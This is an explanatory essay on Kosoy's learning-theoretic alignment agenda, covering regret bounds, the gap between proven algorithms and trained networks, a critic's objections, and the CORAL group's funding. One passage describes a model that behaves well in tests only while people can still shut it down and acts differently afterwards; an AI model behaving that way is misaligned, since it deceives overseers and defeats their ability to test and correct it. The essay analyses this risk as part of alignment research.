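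The same holds for linear robust bandits. Kosoy and Pathak derive the √T lower bound on regret from the one for ordinary linear bandits, because the adversary may use the same payout distribution every round, which gives the learner an ordinary bandit problem. Training also can't get around the NP-hardness results if we count the time it takes.

These limits can disprove an exaggerated claim, but they can't show that a system is safe. They also may not apply to the problem a network faces. If the machine has two unlabelled buttons and one destroys it, no learner without prior information can avoid a serious risk of pressing the wrong one. But if the network's training data included the machine's manual, the network may already be able to pick the safe one.

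### Building the designed agent

The most direct way to satisfy the coverage condition is to run the algorithm in the theorem. For Kosoy and Pathak's boat, this means the code carries out each step correctly, the solver's errors stay within the limits the proof allows, and nobody changes the exploration rule to get better results.

The operator also has to choose the number of rounds in advance, because the algorithm uses it to set λ. If the operator chooses a million and leaves the controller running longer, the theorem doesn't cover the rounds after the millionth. A standard remedy is to restart the algorithm with twice as many rounds each time. For a bound proportional to √T, this makes the total bound at most about 3.4 times as large.

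Engineers can check all of this for a short program, but the available algorithms, including Kosoy and Pathak's and the one Aryal and colleagues built, handle only very simple worlds.

A mathematician who studied the theory for more than three months under Kosoy's mentorship doubted in 2023 that this route would be ready in time, expecting opaque training methods to produce transformative AI before anyone devised a method they understood. Another researcher agrees that alignment needs a more rigorous theory of agency but doubts that explicitly Bayesian methods will soon compete with huge neural networks at predicting language.

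Kosoy hopes that compositional learning will narrow the gap. Many parts of the world follow similar rules, and an algorithm that exploited this might need exponentially less data and computing time. In a funding proposal, Kosoy suggests that a theory of compositional learning could lead to new algorithms that are competitive and have provable guarantees. It might also explain why deep learning generalises well.

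### Arguing from a simpler algorithm

Designers could instead build a system that resembles a proven algorithm and argue that the differences don't matter. Kosoy's example is deep Q-learning, which resembles Q-learning. Q-learning keeps a table that estimates the future reward for each action in each state. After every step, it moves one estimate part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. These estimates provably converge to the correct values under suitable conditions. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network, and the proof no longer applies.

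A tiny example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an agent goes from state 1 to state 2 and then stops, without ever receiving a reward. The correct value of both states is 0. A network with a single weight w gives state 1 the value w and state 2 the value 2w. The discount factor is 0.9, and each update moves the estimate for state 1 a tenth of the way towards its target. If training uses only the step from state 1 to state 2, each update changes the weight to

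w + 0.1 × (0.9 × 2w − w) = 1.08w.

After 100 updates, the weight is about 2,200 times as large as at the start, although the true value of every state is zero. A table wouldn't have this problem, because changing the entry for state 1 doesn't change the entry for state 2. In the network, both estimates depend on the same weight, so every update moves the target further away.

The network learns the correct values if training uses the step out of state 2 as often as the other step. Each pair of updates then multiplies the weight by about 0.65, so both estimates shrink toward 0. Whether learning fails when the network replaces the table therefore depends on the training data.

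Deep Q-learning shows that this kind of analogy can lead to a useful algorithm, but its designers could try different versions and keep the ones that worked. An operator relying on an analogy for safety can't use trial and error if one failure would be catastrophic. They would have to list the ways the real system differs from the one the proof covers, then show for each that it can't cause serious harm.

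### Proving that deep learning already qualifies

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes it as plausible that transformers, the networks behind most language models, already learn the kind of prior Kosoy is looking for, one that is both realistic and efficient to learn. If someone could prove this, it might become possible to prove theorems about existing systems.

Similar methods work well on text, images and sound, which is the main evidence that these very different kinds of data share some property that makes learning feasible. Kosoy suspects that the property has to do with how the world divides into parts, and into processes that run at different scales of space and time. Nobody has described it mathematically, and the rigorous results cover only special cases, such as networks with two or three layers.

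Even a complete theory of deep learning would need to be connected to a theory of agents. A proof that a transformer makes few mistakes when it predicts any sequence in some rich class would not by itself cover a controller, which also has to choose actions that affect what it observes next. Kosoy would like to combine the two theories, using strongly supported conjectures where proofs are missing.

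Despite this, Kosoy gives deep learning theory a low priority because many academics already work on it and a breakthrough might make AI systems much more capable. Kosoy still thinks alignment researchers can reasonably do this work if they are well placed for it and prepared to keep dangerous results to themselves.

Kosoy gave Petillo further reasons to study agents in general. Today's algorithms may not be the ones that lead to artificial general intelligence. The theory also has to cover people, since an AI needs a model of humans to learn their values.

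These are good reasons for a small group to work on something else, but they don't make the missing theory less important. An operator who already uses a trained network can't replace it with an algorithm that doesn't exist yet, so only a theory of deep learning could provide a proof about their system.

### Whether the theory is worth pursuing

The critic who studied with Kosoy accepted that a theory of ideal agents could be useful in principle. An ideal chess player searches every continuation, so we can prove that it will never fall for a simple four-move checkmate. We can't prove the same about AlphaZero, a neural-network chess program, from its weights. But if AlphaZero is close enough to the ideal player, we can expect it to avoid that checkmate too.

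The critic doubted that dangerous AI systems would be close enough to any ideal. Napoleon had goals and sometimes changed his mind in response to evidence, so he in some sense approximated a rational agent. But understanding the difference between Bayesian and infra-Bayesian decision-making wouldn't have helped British generals predict his movements. The critic expected the first AI systems capable of defeating humanity to be a similar jumble of heuristics.

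A theory would be most useful in situations that nobody can safely test. We don't need one to find out whether AlphaZero avoids a four-move checkmate, because we can play the moves against it. But the situations we can't safely test are also the ones in which it is hardest to check that a real system is close to the ideal.

Kosoy guesses that it will still be useful to view real systems as approximate infra-Bayesian agents. In a reply to the critic's review, Kosoy pointed out that infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning is a standard for agents to meet, not a particular algorithm, so a neural network could meet it. Researchers could already estimate a network's infra-Bayesian regret against particular hypotheses and adversaries, but these estimates would not bound its regret against all hypotheses and adversaries.

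The critic also complained that the theory had produced many definitions but few results about what its agents could do. This is less true now than in 2023, because the theorem for multi-step tasks and the polynomial-time learner have both appeared since then. Neither result brings a trained network closer to the ideal, so the comparison with Napoleon still applies.

*AI Alignment Metastrategy* sets out Kosoy's case for developing the theory before building more powerful systems. Everyone else would stop work on AI capabilities as far as possible. Researchers would develop the theory until they could propose an alignment protocol with high confidence, then test it in ways that would do little harm if the theory were wrong. They would return to the theory whenever a test failed, and otherwise move on to more ambitious tests.

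Kosoy contrasts this with the stated plan of the more safety-conscious AI companies, which is to find a way to make AI more capable, try to align the new system, check it using tests and interpretability tools (methods for examining a model's internal workings), and repeat. Under this plan, a developer's argument for safety rests mainly on evidence about a particular model.

One weakness of this evidence is that a model might behave well in every test only because it recognises that people can still shut it down. It would then behave differently once they no longer could. Interpretability tools might reveal the model's real motives, but developers would need some way to check the tools. Kosoy argues that checking them requires either a theory or another reliable way to measure alignment.

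Kosoy also told Petillo that researchers can't safely extrapolate from measurements without a theory. A trend may hold for years and then break because the system has changed fundamentally or developers have switched algorithms. This is a strong objection to relying on tests alone, but an infra-Bayesian regret bound doesn't yet solve the problem for a neural network. Developers who relied on the bound would still be extrapolating, but from the algorithm it was proved for to the network instead of from old tests to new situations.

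Kosoy accepts that other people may create a dangerous AI before the theory is ready, which is the biggest practical risk for Kosoy's plan. In the interview with Petillo, Kosoy expected AI that threatens human existence to be several decades away, which would leave much more time for this work than many other researchers expect.

### The people and money behind the theory

Kosoy's group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), consisted of only Kosoy and Appel when Kosoy wrote the undated funding proposal. They wanted to hire a third researcher for about a year. They had spent about $400,000 over the previous year, with money from the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a donor lottery. The proposal raised no money.

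Pathak also lists CORAL as his affiliation in the 2026 paper with Kosoy, which ARIA and the funder Coefficient Giving supported. Kosoy has said the main bottleneck is a lack of theorists. Kosoy would eventually like an experimental group to work closely with them. Few people are ready to join the work. According to the 2023 critic, Kosoy believed only three people fully understood the original infra-Bayesian sequence.

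AI systems may now make up for some of this shortage. Kosoy and Pathak developed their paper over a few months, in part through many brainstorming sessions with GPT-5.6 and later GPT-6. They also gave language models notes and writing guidelines, which the models used to draft the appendix proofs over many rounds of feedback. GPT-6 Astra improved the regret bound, making it about ten times smaller after a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

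This is good evidence that AI can help with a well-defined problem in this field. It doesn't show how much time the authors saved, because nobody knows how long they would have taken without AI. Astra also started from a precise setting, a working algorithm and the authors' observations. Much of the work on physicalist superimitation is at an earlier stage, where researchers still have to find the right definitions.

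AI-written proofs also create more work for reviewers. A subtle error in an appendix could invalidate a bound without affecting how the algorithm performs in ordinary tests. Before an operator relied on such a theorem, an independent mathematician would have to check the proof, or someone would have to formalize it so that a computer could verify it.
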